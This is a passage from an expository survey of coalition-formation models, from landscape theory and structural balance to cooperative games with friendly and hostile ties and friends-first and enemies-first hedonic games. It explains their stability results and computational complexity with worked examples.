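| Second | Soviet Union, Greece, Yugoslavia | the other fourteen |

The first is close to the line-up of the Second World War. It misplaces Poland, which Germany invaded, and Portugal, which stayed neutral and later let the Allies use bases in the Azores. Only 154 of the 65,536 configurations misplace two countries or fewer, so two random guesses would include one this good about once in 213 tries. But chance is a weak baseline, because anyone who knew in 1936 that Britain and France were likely to oppose Germany and Italy could have done much better.

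Axelrod, Mitchell and three colleagues applied a similar model to business in *Coalition Formation in Standard-Setting Alliances* (1995). In 1988, nine computer firms had to choose between two alliances that sponsored rival standards for the Unix operating system. The model assumes that a firm wants to be in a large alliance, because a widely used standard is worth more, but does not want to share it with rivals, especially close ones. It predicts divisions in which no single firm would want to switch alliances, and one of these was close to the actual division.

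Later work loosened the restriction to two blocs. Hatamian, in *On Alliance Prediction by Energy Minimization, Neutrality and Separation of Players*, added a neutral camp and, separately, the effect of physical distance. Either change alone moves Portugal out of the Axis camp. Le Breton, Shapoval and Weber (2021), in *A Game-theoretical Model of the Landscape Theory*, allow any number of blocs and let several countries change sides in gradual steps. They prove that there is always a Pareto optimal configuration that withstands such moves. A configuration with the lowest possible energy is Pareto optimal because any other that made some country better off and none worse off would have even lower energy.

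### Structural balance and Galam's objection

The main criticism of landscape theory concerns "frustration", a term Axelrod and Bennett took from physics. An older idea from social psychology helps explain it. In 1946 Fritz Heider proposed that friends tend to adopt the same attitude towards third parties. If i is friends with both j and k, but j and k are enemies, there is pressure on i to choose between them or on j and k to make peace. In 1956 Cartwright and Harary turned this into a theorem about networks in which every pair is either friendly or hostile. They called such a network balanced if every three agents have either three friendly ties or one friendly tie and two hostile ones. They proved that in a balanced network, either everyone is friends with everyone or there are two camps, with friendship inside each and hostility between them.

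Hiller (2011), in *Alliance Formation and Coercion in Networks*, sketches a short proof. Pick any agent i.

1. Two friends of i must be friends with each other, or the three would have two friendly ties and one hostile one.
2. Two enemies of i must also be friends, or all three ties would be hostile.
3. A friend of i and an enemy of i must be enemies, or again there would be two friendly ties and one hostile one.

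So i and its friends form one camp and i's enemies, if it has any, form the other.

In 1967 Davis argued that three mutual enemies are under less pressure to change than a person and two friends who dislike each other. If triples of mutual enemies are allowed, the network is called weakly balanced and can have any number of camps. Hiller mentions a study of more than 300,000 players of the online game Pardus that supports the weak version. For the strong version he cites six European powers that realigned, between the Three Emperors' League of the 1870s and the British-Russian agreement of 1907, into the two camps that fought the First World War.

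In a hedonic game on a network with either kind of balance, each camp can form a team in which every agent is with all its friends and none of its enemies. No agent could do better in any other team, under any of the three rules for weighing friends against enemies. The three-person chain is the smallest network that cannot be divided this way.

Physicists call a set of ties frustrated if no division into two sides can put all friends together and all enemies apart. When every pair has a tie, this is the same as being unbalanced. Axelrod and Bennett gave the example of Israel, Syria and Iraq. If all three dislike one another, two of them must still share a bloc. In *Comment on "A landscape theory of aggregation"* (1998), the physicist Serge Galam objected that the ties Axelrod and Bennett derived from their data involve no frustration. He argues that they form a Mattis spin glass, which looks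 disordered but becomes perfectly ordered after a change of variables. In a balanced network, the change is to relabel one camp, which makes all ties friendly. Galam concludes that most of what Axelrod and Bennett infer about instability applies instead to the Edwards–Anderson spin glass, which does involve frustration. He gives the mathematics in *Fragmentation versus Stability in Bimodal Coalitions* (1996).

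Axelrod and Bennett (1998), in *Response to Galam's Comment*, pointed to the model's success in predicting the alignment of the seventeen countries. That success supports the model's predictions but does not answer Galam's objection to its explanation. If the ties already sorted the countries into two camps, the camps would be easier to predict, and frustration would play no part in the result.

A landscape can have two valleys even when no tie is hostile, so the two valleys don't show that the ties are frustrated either. Litinskii and Kaganowa (2020), in *Bimodal coalitions and neural networks*, study a case with two uniform groups and map how the outcome depends on the ties within and between them. A small example of this type has two groups of two agents, with friendly ties of 3 inside each group and 1 across. If the groups start in different blocs, they stay there, because an agent who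 switches gives up 3 and gains only 2. Having all four in one bloc is also stable, and is better for everyone.

Galam's later work no longer assumes that countries stop when no immediate switch helps them. In *Rational Instability in the Natural Coalition Forming* (2012), countries keep searching after reaching a local maximum, and coalitions of self-interested countries often never settle.

### Dividing what a group produces

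Landscape theory fixes what each country gets from each ally. Deng and Papadimitriou (1994), in *On the Complexity of Cooperative Solution Concepts*, instead study groups that produce a total which their members must agree how to divide. A set of agents S is worth w(S), the sum of the ties between its members. In their example of a highway network, a group of cities earns the income from the roads between them.

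Negative ties reduce the total a group produces. In an example from *On the Complexity of Core, Kernel, and Bargaining Set* (2008), players a and b produce 2 together. Adding player d brings ties of 3 and −1, so the three produce 4. The game has four players, and the values of its five ties determine the worth of all sixteen sets of players.

Let N be the whole group, and let w(S) be the amount a set S could produce by itself. Under core stability with transfers, a division of w(N) is in the core if every set S receives at least w(S). The condition depends only on each set's total, because if a set could produce more by breaking away, its members could divide the surplus so that each of them gains.

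One natural division gives each agent half of each of its ties. Consider what a set S receives in total.

1. A tie between two members of S counts twice, once for each end, at half its value each time. Together these ties contribute exactly w(S).
2. A tie between a member and an outsider counts once, at half its value.
3. So S receives w(S) plus half the sum of the ties that cross its boundary.

If no set has a negative boundary sum, the equal split gives every set at least its own worth, so it is in the core. If some set S has a negative boundary sum, no division is in the core. The whole group's worth, w(N), is w(S) plus the worth of everyone else plus the boundary sum. Because the boundary sum is negative, S and the others would produce more in total if they separated. Any division of w(N) therefore gives at least one side less than it could produce alone. Thus the core is non-empty exactly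 when no boundary sum is negative.

The equal split is also the Shapley value, which pays each agent its average contribution over all orders in which the agents could arrive. The second of a tie's two agents to arrive contributes the tie's whole value, and each of them is second in half of the orders. A set's complaint is the amount by which its worth exceeds what it receives. Deng and Papadimitriou show that the equal split is also the nucleolus, the division that makes the largest complaint as small as possible, then the second largest, and so on. Under the equal split, S and the rest of the group have the same complaint, half the boundary sum with its sign reversed. Any division that lowered one of these two complaints would raise the other.

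The equal split is easy to calculate and belongs to the core if anything does. Finding out whether the core contains anything is hard, because a group of n agents has 2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1 boundaries to check. Deng and Papadimitriou prove that deciding whether a negative boundary exists is NP-complete. They start from the maximum cut problem, which asks whether a network with non-negative ties can be divided into two sides so that the ties between them add up to more than some number K.

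The construction reverses the sign of every original tie and adds two new agents. Each new agent has a tie of M to every original agent, where M is the sum of the original ties before the reversal. The new agents have a tie of K − nM to each other, where n is the number of original agents. If a boundary leaves the new agents on the same side, it cuts at least one tie of M, which is enough to offset all the reversed ties, so the total value of the ties it cuts can't be negative. If a boundary separates the new agents, it also cuts each original agent off from exactly one of them. These n ties add up to nM, which cancels the −nM, so the total is K minus the original values of the reversed ties that the boundary cuts. This total is negative exactly when those original values add up to more than K.

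If all ties are positive or zero, no boundary can be negative, so the core is never empty. An algorithm can also check in polynomial time whether a proposed division is in the core. Deng and Papadimitriou treat each tie as a source of money that can flow to either of its two agents, up to the amount each agent receives in the division. The division is in the core exactly when all the money can reach the agents within these limits. The stable divisions are therefore those that split each tie between its two agents in some proportion, equal or not.

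### When agents can outbid each other

If every team must split the value of each tie equally, the game becomes hedonic again. Teammates i and j each get ½w(i,j) from their tie. These values are additively separable and symmetric, so a Nash-stable partition exists no matter how many ties are negative.

Such a rule also prevents bidding. In a three-person chain, suppose the ties are +1 between A and B, +1 between B and C, and −5 between A and C. All three together are worth −3, so they will not form one team. If they may form separate teams, an outcome with transfers consists of a partition into teams and a division of each team's worth among its members. It is stable if no set of people could produce more together than they now receive in total.

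Under the equal-split rule, {A,B}, {C} gives A and B ½ each and C nothing. It is core stable because B would get no more from C than from A. With transfers, C can offer B 0.6 and keep 0.4. A can respond by offering 0.7, and C by offering 0.8, until B has the whole gain of 1. This follows from the conditions, because C is alone and gets 0, but B and C together must get at least 1, so B gets 1 and A gets 0. The partition {A}, {B,C} is also stable with the same payoffs.

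B has this advantage because A and C are enemies and can only compete for B. If the tie between A and C were 0, all three could work together and produce 2, and a division of ½ for A, 1 for B and ½ for C would be stable.

Suppose five agents form a ring in which neighbours have ties of +1 and all other pairs have ties of −10. With transfers, no outcome is stable. Under the equal-split rule, however, {1,2}, {3,4}, {5} is core stable. Agents 1 to 4 each get ½, and none of them can do better, because any team of three or more contains a pair tied at −10. Agent 5 would like a partner, but neither neighbour would gain by switching.

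With transfers, each of the five neighbouring pairs must receive at least 1 between them, or they would break away. Adding up these five requirements counts every agent twice, so the agents must receive at least 2.5 in total. But five agents can form at most two pairs, which produce only 2, so the core is empty. The agent left alone, say agent 5, can offer a neighbour more than that neighbour gets now. If it offers 0.6 to agent 1, agent 1 leaves agent 2, which can then make the same offer to agent 3.

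Once transfers are possible, the ring from the previous section, in which agents value the next neighbour at 2 and the previous one at 1, becomes the same game as the ring with equal values. Each neighbouring pair has a joint gain of 3, so the agents would need 7.5 in total to keep every pair from breaking away, but they can produce only 6. Without transfers, the two rings behave differently because agents with equal values are indifferent between their neighbours and have no reason to switch. With transfers, a neighbour can persuade them to switch by offering a larger share of the gain.

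A penalty for breaking away can restore stability. Deng and Papadimitriou also consider the ε-core, in which a group may receive up to ε less than it is worth. In the equal ring, ε has to be at least ⅓ if payments stay within teams. At ε = ⅓, agents 1 and 4, who are next to the single agent 5, take ⅔ each, and their partners take ⅓ each. Agents 5 and 1 together receive ⅔, as do agents 2 and 3, so each of these pairs gets exactly ⅓ less than it is worth.

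### Enemies who cannot be in the same team

In Deng and Papadimitriou's game, enough friendly ties can always make up for a hostile one, but some enmities cannot be offset this way. *Signed Graph Games* (Skibski, Suzuki and colleagues, 2020) mentions the Polish senate, where the party PiS won 48% of the seats, more than any other party, but could not elect a speaker from its own ranks because no other party would support it. In the paper's model, a team is feasible only if no two members are enemies and a path of friendly ties inside the team connects every two members. Two agents without a tie can be in the same team if friends link them. The worth of a feasible team can be any number and need not be a sum of values for pairs of members.

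Skibski and colleagues ask how much each player should receive. They adapt Roger Myerson's answer for networks with only friendly ties. It follows from two conditions.

- Adding or removing a tie, friendly or hostile, changes the payoffs of its two players by the same amount.
- The players in a connected part of the network, counting ties of both kinds, together receive that part's worth if it is feasible, and 0 if it contains enemies.

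The only way of dividing payoffs that meets both conditions is the Shapley value of a modified game. In this game, a set of players splits into its connected parts. Each feasible part contributes its worth, and each part containing enemies contributes 0.

For example, suppose player 1 is friends with 2 and 3, players 4 and 5 are enemies, and a team of s players is worth 2s − 1. Players 1, 2 and 3 are worth 5 together. Player 1 receives 2, and players 2 and 3 receive 1½ each, because they can cooperate only through player 1. Players 4 and 5 receive nothing, although each would be worth 1 alone.

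The payoffs of 4 and 5 depend on how we value a set that contains enemies, and Skibski and colleagues discuss several options. One is to give the whole set a worth of 0, but then players 1 and 2 would suffer from a quarrel between 4 and 5 that has nothing to do with them. Another is to let the set split up in the best possible way, so that 4 and 5 each keep 1, but in some games a new enmity would then make a set worth more by forcing it into a better division. They chose a middle course, which they compare to a wedding where a conflict between two guests at a table makes their own circle of friends uncomfortable but doesn't affect a separate group that doesn't know them.

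The result measures each player's position and does not predict which teams will form. If players 2 and 3 become enemies, player 1 receives 1 and the other two receive −½ each, so both would rather be alone. If the players could choose their teams and bargain, player 1 would work with one of the two and take 2 of the 3 they produce, leaving the other two players with 1 each. The title of the fuller version, *Measuring power in coalitional games with friends, enemies and allies* (2022), describes the work's purpose more exactly. Skibski and colleagues also give an algorithm whose running time grows with the number of feasible teams, so enmities make the calculation faster.

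### Choosing whom to befriend and whom to oppose

Hiller's model lets agents choose their friends and enemies, which all of the previous models take as given, and stronger agents take from weaker ones. In the simpler 2011 version, every pair produces a surplus of 1, which friends split equally. If only one of the two is hostile, they divide the surplus according to their strength, where each agent's strength is 1 plus its number of friends. If both are hostile, the surplus is lost.

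In the simplest case, enemies divide the surplus in proportion to their strength. Five agents who are all friends get 2 each. If four of them turn on the fifth, they have strength 4 and the victim has strength 1, so each of the four takes ⅘ of its surplus with the victim. Each then has 3 × ½ + ⅘ = 2.3, and the victim has 4 × ⅕ = 0.8. No agent can gain by changing its behaviour alone. If the victim became hostile in return, it would lose its remaining ⅕ of each surplus.

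Hiller (2017), in *Friends and enemies*, drops the shared surplus and keeps only what enemies take from each other. Agent i's payoff is

u_i = (the sum of f(n_i, n_j) over all enemies j) − ε × (the fights i picks) − κ × (i's enemies).

Here n_i is i's strength, ε is what an agent loses by picking a fight, which is positive but may be tiny, and κ is a further loss to each side from conflict, which may be 0. What one agent gains through f, the other loses. An agent's gain through f is 0 against an equal, rises with its own strength and falls with its enemy's. Friends add nothing directly to an agent's payoff. They help only by making the agent stronger and because peace avoids the loss κ.

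In a Nash equilibrium of this model, no agent would gain by changing its own friendly and hostile links. Hiller proves that in every equilibrium, agents of equal strength are friends and agents of unequal strength are enemies. Either everyone is friends with everyone, or the agents form cliques of different strength, each taking payoff from all the weaker ones. If all agents start out equally strong, the cliques must differ in size.

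The proof starts with two observations. No agent returns hostility, because the conflict exists anyway and being hostile lowers its payoff by ε. No agent starts a conflict with one at least as strong as itself, because it would give up ε only to lose or draw. The strongest agents are therefore all friends. Now suppose that two of them, i and j, choose different victims: i attacks k and befriends l, while j attacks l and befriends k. Suppose also that j does at least as well as i. If i copies j's choices, it becomes as strong as j, but l loses a friend and becomes weaker. So i gains more from l than j did, and ends up better off. Agents of top strength must therefore attack the same victims, and Hiller repeats the argument down the ranks.

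This gives structural balance a different foundation from Heider's. Friends agree about third parties because each attacker gains more from a victim with fewer friends. To test how much depends on this incentive, Hiller lets a stronger agent take a fixed amount from any weaker one, and finds that unbalanced equilibria then exist. He also cites a bullying study by Huitsing and colleagues, which found balance in networks of liking and bullying but not in networks of liking and disliking. This result fits his explanation better than it fits a general wish for consistency.

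When agents are equally strong, two equilibria always exist, one in which everyone is friends and one in which everyone else sides against a single agent. Whether others exist depends on how much a small advantage in strength is worth. If having one more friend than the enemy secures almost the maximum gain, an equilibrium can have many cliques, but each must be larger than all smaller cliques combined. For example, cliques of 1, 2 and 4 agents are possible, but cliques of 1, 2 and 3 are not, because an agent in the pair could befriend the single agent, reach strength 3, and escape all three of its attackers. If gains rise almost in proportion to strength, an equilibrium has at most two cliques.

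Agents who deviate together can upset most of these equilibria. With cliques of three and four, three members of the larger could recruit one member of the smaller, form a new clique of four, and attack the three agents left over. Hiller shows that only the all-against-one equilibrium can survive every joint deviation that benefits all who take part, and even it sometimes fails. In one of his examples of this equilibrium, with five agents, each of the four attackers earns 3, but three of them could turn on the fourth and earn 4 each.

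Total payoffs are highest when everyone is friends, since fighting only transfers payoffs between agents and adds costs. But Hiller proves that any move from one equilibrium to another leaves at least one agent worse off. Agents who take payoffs from a victim would lose under universal friendship, and the model doesn't let the victim pay them to accept it.

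## Agents who put having friends first

Agents in the friends-first model want friends for their own sake, whereas Hiller's agents want them for the strength they add. A friends-first agent prefers the team with more friends, however many enemies it contains. Dimitrov, Borm and colleagues proposed this rule as one of two "simple priorities" in *Simple Priorities and Core Stability in Hedonic Games* (2004; journal version 2006).

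Under such a rule, agents have to report much less than if they assigned each other arbitrary numbers. Each agent only names its friends, which takes nineteen yes-or-no answers in a game with twenty agents. The core is also never empty, unlike in the ring of five agents. Dimitrov and colleagues proved that every friends-first game has a strictly core-stable partition and that an algorithm can find one in polynomial time, whether or not friendships are mutual.

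*Core Stability and Strategy-Proofness in Hedonic Coalition Formation Problems with Friend-Oriented Preferences* (Klaus, Klijn and Özbilen, 2023) gives the example of researchers at a workshop who have to divide into working groups. Each researcher knows which colleagues they would like to work with. An "enemy" may just be someone unproductive.

### Following the arrows

The algorithm draws an arrow from each agent to each of its friends. A set of agents is strongly connected if one can get from any member to any other by following arrows inside the set. A strongly connected component is a strongly connected set that is not part of a larger one. An agent that cannot reach another agent and get back by following arrows is a component by itself. The algorithm then makes each component a team.

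No agent can belong to two components. If two components shared a member, every agent in one could reach every agent in the other through that member, so together they would form a larger strongly connected set. The components therefore form a partition.

To find one agent's component, we can list everyone the agent can reach by following arrows and everyone who can reach the agent, and keep those on both lists. Repeating this for every agent would duplicate a lot of work. An algorithm Robert Tarjan published in 1972 finds all the components in linear time, which means the number of steps is proportional to the number of agents plus the number of arrows. A thousand agents have at most 999,000 arrows, so it takes a few million steps at most.

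In the three-person chain, A and B are mutual friends, as are B and C, while A and C are enemies. Each agent can be reached from every other by following the arrows, so the algorithm puts all three together. With three agents, a friend is worth 3 and an enemy −1, which gives A and C a utility of 2 each and B a utility of 6. A would rather be alone with B, which would give A a utility of 3, but B would lose a friend. The partitions {A,B}, {C} and {A}, {B,C} are also core stable, but only the team of three is strictly core stable. This was also true under equal weights, but only because a friend and an enemy cancelled out exactly. With these weights, A and C would stay even if they disliked each other somewhat more.

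One-sided friendships can leave an agent out. In an example from Varricchio, P likes Q but dislikes R, while Q and R like each other and dislike P. Arrows lead from P to Q and on to R, but none leads back to P, so the algorithm forms {P} and {Q,R}. P would raise its utility from 0 to 2 by joining the pair, but Q and R would each fall from 3 to 2. The partition is strictly core stable but not Nash stable, since P would join if it did not need anyone's consent.

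Now suppose R starts to like P. The arrows from P to Q, Q to R and R to P form a loop, so the algorithm puts all three in one team, even though P has no mutual friendships. R has a utility of 6 there, and P and Q have 2 each. The old partition is still strictly core stable, because adding P to the team of Q and R would give Q an enemy and no new friend. Klaus and colleagues use a game with this structure to show that the strict core can contain more than one partition.

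### Why nobody breaks away

If an arrow leads from one component to another, no path of arrows leads back, because otherwise the two would be one component. We can therefore number the components so that every arrow between two of them runs from the lower number to the higher.

Suppose some set S weakly blocks the partition into components, meaning that at least one member of S gains and none loses. Let V be the highest-numbered component with a member in S.

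1. Agents who are in both S and V have no friends in S outside V. Any arrows they have out of V lead to higher-numbered components, and S contains nobody from those.
2. S must contain all of V. If it contained only a part, an arrow would lead from some agent i in that part to an agent in the rest of V, because V is strongly connected. By joining S, agent i would lose this friend and, by step 1, gain no new one. It would be worse off, however many enemies it escaped.
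3. S cannot contain anyone outside V. If it did, the members of V would keep the same friends and have at least one more enemy.
4. S is therefore V itself, which is already a team, so nobody gains from forming it. This contradicts the assumption that S weakly blocks the partition.

The proof doesn't require comparing one friend with another, because in step 2 agent i keeps only some of its friends and gains no new ones. Klaus and colleagues use this to extend the result to all preferences for which adding an enemy makes a team worse, and adding a friend makes it better even if any number of enemies join too. Under these preferences, an agent may care more about some friends than about others. For an agent with two friends and one enemy, thirteen rankings of its possible teams meet these conditions, including the one based only on the numbers of friends and enemies.

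The priority of friends over enemies is essential, though. If agents only had to consider friends good and enemies bad, the ring of five agents would qualify, and its core is empty.

Other core-stable partitions may exist, but their teams cannot be larger than those the algorithm forms. If a team is not strongly connected, it has a member i whom some teammates cannot reach by following arrows inside the team. The teammates who cannot reach i do not like anyone in the team who can, since they could then reach i as well. They would all be better off leaving together, so the partition is not core stable. Every team in a core-stable partition is therefore strongly connected and lies within a single component. Klaus and colleagues, who mainly study whether agents have reason to lie to this algorithm about their friends, rely on this fact throughout.

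### Top responsiveness

Shortly before the friends-first model appeared, the economists Alcalde and Revilla (2003) found a more general reason for this kind of stability. In *Researching with Whom?*, they studied how researchers form teams when each looks for people who complement their own abilities. For any group S that contains agent i, let the best part of S be the team that i would most like to form from members of S. Agent i's preferences are top responsive if they meet three conditions.

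- Every group has a single best part.
- If the best part of S is better than the best part of T, then i prefers S to T.
- If S and T have the same best part and S is a smaller group inside T, then i prefers S.

Alcalde and Revilla illustrate this with nine researchers from three fields, a, b and c, who need at least one researcher from each field to complete a project. Researcher c₃ cares most about the quality of the project and then about the importance of their own role in it. They would rather work with a₁ and b₁ than with a₁ and b₂, because b₁ is a better researcher than b₂. They would also rather work with just a₁ and b₁ than with a₁, b₁ and b₂, because adding b₂ would not improve the project and would make c₃'s role less important.

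Friends-first preferences are top responsive. For each agent, the best part of any group consists of the agent and its friends in the group, and every other member makes the group worse. Aziz and Brandl (2012), in *Existence of Stability in Hedonic Coalition Formation Games*, credit Suzuki and Sung with noticing that top responsiveness explains the result of Dimitrov and colleagues.

Under top responsiveness, the top covering algorithm finds a stable partition. In Dimitrov and Sung's simplified version, each agent points to the other members of its favorite subset of the whole group. The algorithm finds the set of agents each agent can reach by following these arrows, and makes the smallest such set a team. It then removes this team and repeats the process with the remaining agents, who may now point to different people. In a friends-first game, the smallest set is always a component from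 which no arrows lead out, so the teams are again the strongly connected components.

With other top-responsive preferences, removing a team can create new attractions. One of Alcalde and Revilla's examples has five researchers, whose favourite teammates are as follows.

| Researcher | Favourite teammates | Everyone reached, including the researcher |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| 2 | 3 | 2, 3, 4 |
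| 3 | 2, 4 | 2, 3, 4 |
| 4 | 2, 3 | 2, 3, 4 |
| 5 | 1, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 |

The first team is {2,3,4}. Researcher 1 did not want researcher 5 in a team with the other three, but prefers researcher 5 to working alone. Researcher 5 also prefers company to working alone, so the two form the second team.

Alcalde and Revilla proved that this procedure always gives a core-stable partition. Dimitrov and Sung showed in *Top responsiveness and stable partitions in coalition formation games* (2005) that a strictly core-stable partition always exists.

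Klaus and colleagues prove their result for some preferences that are not top responsive. Suppose an agent likes B more than C and dislikes D. It could put friends first and still prefer a team with C to a team with B and D, since each contains one friend. Top responsiveness rules this out because the best part of the team with B and D is the team with B alone, which the agent prefers to the team with C. Researcher 1's preferences, by contrast, are top responsive but do not put friends first, since a friends-first agent could not welcome researcher 5 in one team and object to the same person in another.

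### A hundred people in a circle

Agents may get little utility from the stable partition. Suppose that 100 people stand in a circle and each likes only the next person. Following these likes around the circle leads from any person to every other, so the algorithm puts all 100 in one team. Each then has 1 friend and 98 enemies, for a utility of 100 − 98 = 2.

Still, no smaller group could do better. Any such group contains a person whose next neighbour is outside it. That person has no friend in the group, so their utility there would be at most 0 and they would lose by joining.

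Klaus and colleagues show that when friendships form a single circle, one team of everybody is also the only core-stable partition. In any other partition, each team has a member with no friend in it, who would leave unless already alone. That leaves only the partition in which everyone is alone, which the whole circle blocks because all 100 people prefer a utility of 2 to 0.

This outcome depends on how much a friend is worth. If a friend is worth w and an enemy −1, each person gets w − 98 from the team of 100. When w is greater than 98, this team is the only core-stable partition. When w is less than 98, everyone would rather be alone, and that is the only stable outcome. Accepting the friends-first prediction therefore means believing that one friend makes up for 98 people one would rather avoid, or for 998 in a circle of 1,000. The assumption may be reasonable for a study group of five,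 but it becomes much harder to believe as groups grow. The model also has no neutral agents, which matters because most of the "enemies" in a real circle of 100 would be strangers.

The team is also fragile. If one person stops liking the next, the loop is broken, and the algorithm puts each of the 100 people in a team of one.

In the circle, the algorithm's partition is at least the only stable one. But if two departments each consist of 50 mutual friends, and one mutual friendship connects them while all other pairs across the departments are enemies, the algorithm merges them because of that one friendship. The two people it connects each gain a friend and 49 enemies, while the other 98 people each gain 50 enemies and no friends.

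Keeping the departments apart is also strictly core stable. Only the two connected people could gain from a change, and each would need to be in a team with all 50 of their friends. Each one's 49 colleagues would then have an extra enemy and no extra friend, so they would refuse. The separate departments are better for 98 of the 100 people, but the algorithm never produces them, because it always forms the largest teams that core stability allows. Someone who wants to use a finer partition needs another way to tell whether it is stable.

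### Checking is harder than finding

Woeginger conjectured that core stability can be checked in polynomial time when agents put friends first. The question stayed open for about a decade, until Chen and colleagues proved that the problem is coNP-complete for both the core and the strict core. A stable partition is easy to find, but there is probably no efficient way to check whether any given partition is stable. The proof that the algorithm's own partition is stable relies on its teams being whole components. This argument does not apply to partitions with smaller teams, where a blocking team could be almost any group of agents.

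It is easy to find a blocking team in which every member has more friends than in its current team, if one exists. We give each agent a quota of one more than its number of friends in its current team. We then delete every agent who has fewer friends than its quota among the agents that remain, and repeat this until no one else has to be deleted. Any agents left form a blocking team. For example, if the 100 people in the circle are all alone, everyone has a quota of 1 and meets it, so all 100 together form a blocking team.

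If nobody is left, any blocking team must have a member who gains no friends and benefits only from having fewer enemies. The new team must then be smaller than that member's current one. The difficulty comes from these cases, where an agent may leave a large team for another with just one fewer member.

Chen and colleagues' proof relies on this size limit. They start from exact cover by 3-sets, the problem of choosing triples so that each element is in exactly one of them, and turn each instance of this problem into a game with a proposed partition. The construction works as follows for an instance with six elements.

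1. Each element has a representative, who is in a team with a private circle of 54 agents. The representative has one friend and 53 enemies in this team. The agents in the private circle can never be part of a blocking team, because they already have all their friends.
2. Intermediaries connect the six representatives in a loop. A representative will only leave if the next intermediary comes too, who in turn needs others, and so on to the next representative. If one of them joins a blocking team, all six must.
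3. For each element, some intermediaries will only join along with agents who stand for a triple containing that element. The six agents for a triple only join together. A blocking team that includes the representatives must therefore include enough triples to cover every element.
4. A representative has only one friend in the blocking team, just as before, so it must have fewer than 53 enemies there. The team can thus have at most 54 members. The representatives and intermediaries take up 42 places, which leaves room for exactly two triples.

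Two triples can cover six elements only if they do not overlap, so a blocking team of this kind exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution. Chen and colleagues design the friendships so that no other kind of team can block the partition. Like the circle of 100 people, the private circles hold together teams in which agents accept many enemies for one friend.

The problem stays hard even if each agent has at most four arrows to or from it, and even if the friendship graph is planar, meaning it can be drawn without arrows crossing. So the problem doesn't become easy just because people know only a few others or mostly befriend those who live nearby. Other restrictions do make it easier. An agent's degree is the number of others it has an arrow to or from.

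| Restriction | Checking core or strict core stability |
|---|---|
| The arrows form no loops | polynomial time |
| Removing one arrow would break all loops | coNP-complete |
| No agent has a degree above 2 | polynomial time |
| No agent has a degree above 4 | coNP-complete |
| Teams in the given partition have at most k members | polynomial time for each fixed k |
| Teams have at most k members and degrees are bounded | fixed-parameter tractable |
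| Teams have at most k members and removing a few arrows would break all loops | fixed-parameter tractable |

Without loops, every component is a single agent, so the only core-stable partition leaves everybody alone. This could describe authors who each admire only more famous authors. But one arrow from a famous author back to an obscure one can create many loops at once. Chen and colleagues prove that checking whether a partition is core stable is already hard with one such arrow, even if nobody has more than three friends.

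Checking can still be hard when all friendships are mutual. If nobody has more than two friends, the friendships form only rows and rings, and checking takes polynomial time. If agents can have up to eight friends, checking is coNP-complete, even when the friendship graph is planar.

Small teams help because, if the quota test finds nothing, any blocking team has at most k members, so one can try every set of up to k agents. With 100 agents, that means 166,750 sets for teams of up to three and more than 17 trillion for teams of up to ten. Chen and colleagues show that, under standard assumptions, no algorithm can avoid this kind of growth if only team size is limited.

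They get faster algorithms by also limiting either the agents' degrees or f, the number of arrows that must be removed to break all loops. If f is limited, a core-stable partition can have at most f teams with more than one member, because each such team contains a loop and so at least one of these arrows. Since teams have at most k members, at most k × f agents have teammates. The algorithm can try the possible combinations of these agents and search for loners who would complete a blocking team.

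## Agents who put avoiding enemies first

Under the enemies-first rule, one enemy outweighs any number of friends. Dimitrov and colleagues proposed both this rule and its opposite, the friends-first rule, under which one friend makes up for any number of enemies. Durand, Erlacher and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Complexity of Hedonic Games with Enemy-Oriented Preferences*, give the example of politicians forming groups. A larger group has more influence, but ideological conflicts stop some politicians from working together.

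### Only groups of mutual friends

With n agents, each friend in an agent's team adds 1 to its utility and each enemy subtracts n. An agent with at least one enemy in its team has at most n − 2 friends there, so its utility is at most (n − 2) − n = −2. It would prefer to be alone, with a utility of 0, so no agent in a core-stable partition has an enemy in its team.

When agents put avoiding enemies first, one-sided friendships are irrelevant. If P likes Q but Q dislikes P, Q will never stay in a team with P, so P might as well count Q as an enemy. We can therefore draw the game as an undirected graph with a line between two agents only if each likes the other. A set of agents is a clique if a line connects every two of them, and a single agent also counts as a clique. The cliques are exactly the teams that every member likes at least as much as being alone.

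In a clique of k agents, everyone has k − 1 friends and no enemies, so each has a utility of k − 1. Teammates therefore agree on how good their team is, and everyone prefers a larger clique to a smaller one.

### Taking the largest clique first

To find a core-stable partition, we can look for a largest clique, make it a team, set its members aside, and repeat with the remaining agents until nobody is left. For example, suppose seven agents have these friendships, and all other pairs are enemies:

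- A, B, C and D are mutual friends.
- D, E and F are mutual friends.
- F and G are mutual friends.

The largest clique is {A,B,C,D}. Among the remaining agents, E, F and G, the largest cliques are {E,F} and {F,G}. If the algorithm picks {E,F}, G ends up alone. E and F would like D to join them, but D would then have two friends instead of three.

Varricchio proves by induction that the result is always core stable. The algorithm forms teams T₁, T₂ and so on, in that order. Nobody has an enemy in their team, so everyone's utility is at least 0. A blocking team must give each member more utility than their present team does, so it must be a clique larger than the present team of each of its members.

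1. No member of T₁ can belong to a blocking team, because T₁ is a largest clique in the whole game.
2. Suppose that no member of the first h − 1 teams can belong to a blocking team. A blocking team that includes a member of T_h then consists only of agents who were still available when the algorithm formed T_h. It would have to be a clique larger than T_h, but T_h was a largest clique among those agents.
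3. So no member of T_h can belong to a blocking team either, and by induction nobody can.

Woeginger gets the same result from Farrell and Scotchmer's 1988 observation about partnerships. If all agents rank teams by the same score, one can form the team with the highest score, set it aside and repeat with the remaining agents. Here a clique's score is its size, and any other team scores 0.

The algorithm can also produce any core-stable partition if it breaks ties the right way. In a core-stable partition, the largest team must be a largest clique. Otherwise all the members of a larger clique would be in teams smaller than that clique, and they would leave to form it. The same reasoning applies to the next-largest team once we set the largest aside.

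How the algorithm breaks ties can determine whether some agents end up alone. Suppose A, B, C and D stand in a row and only neighbours are friends. The algorithm may form {A,B} and {C,D}, or it may form {B,C} first and leave A and D alone. Both partitions are core stable.

### Guaranteed to exist but hard to find

Dimitrov and colleagues proved that finding a core-stable partition is NP-hard under this rule. The difficulty lies in finding a largest clique, which is known to be NP-hard. Given any network, we can treat linked pairs as friends and all other pairs as enemies. The largest team in any core-stable partition of this game is a largest clique in the network. Any fast method for finding core-stable partitions would therefore also find largest cliques fast.

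Building a clique one member at a time can miss the largest one. In the game with seven agents, someone who starts with D and E and then adds F gets stuck with a clique of three, although a clique of four exists. Strongly connected components don't have this problem, because their members can be found in any order.

Checking a given partition is hard for the same reason. Sung and Dimitrov proved this with a construction that Woeginger's survey describes. Suppose we want to know whether a network of 100 people contains ten who are all linked to one another.

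1. Give each of the 100 people eight new companions. Each person and their companions are nine mutual friends, and the companions are enemies of everyone else.
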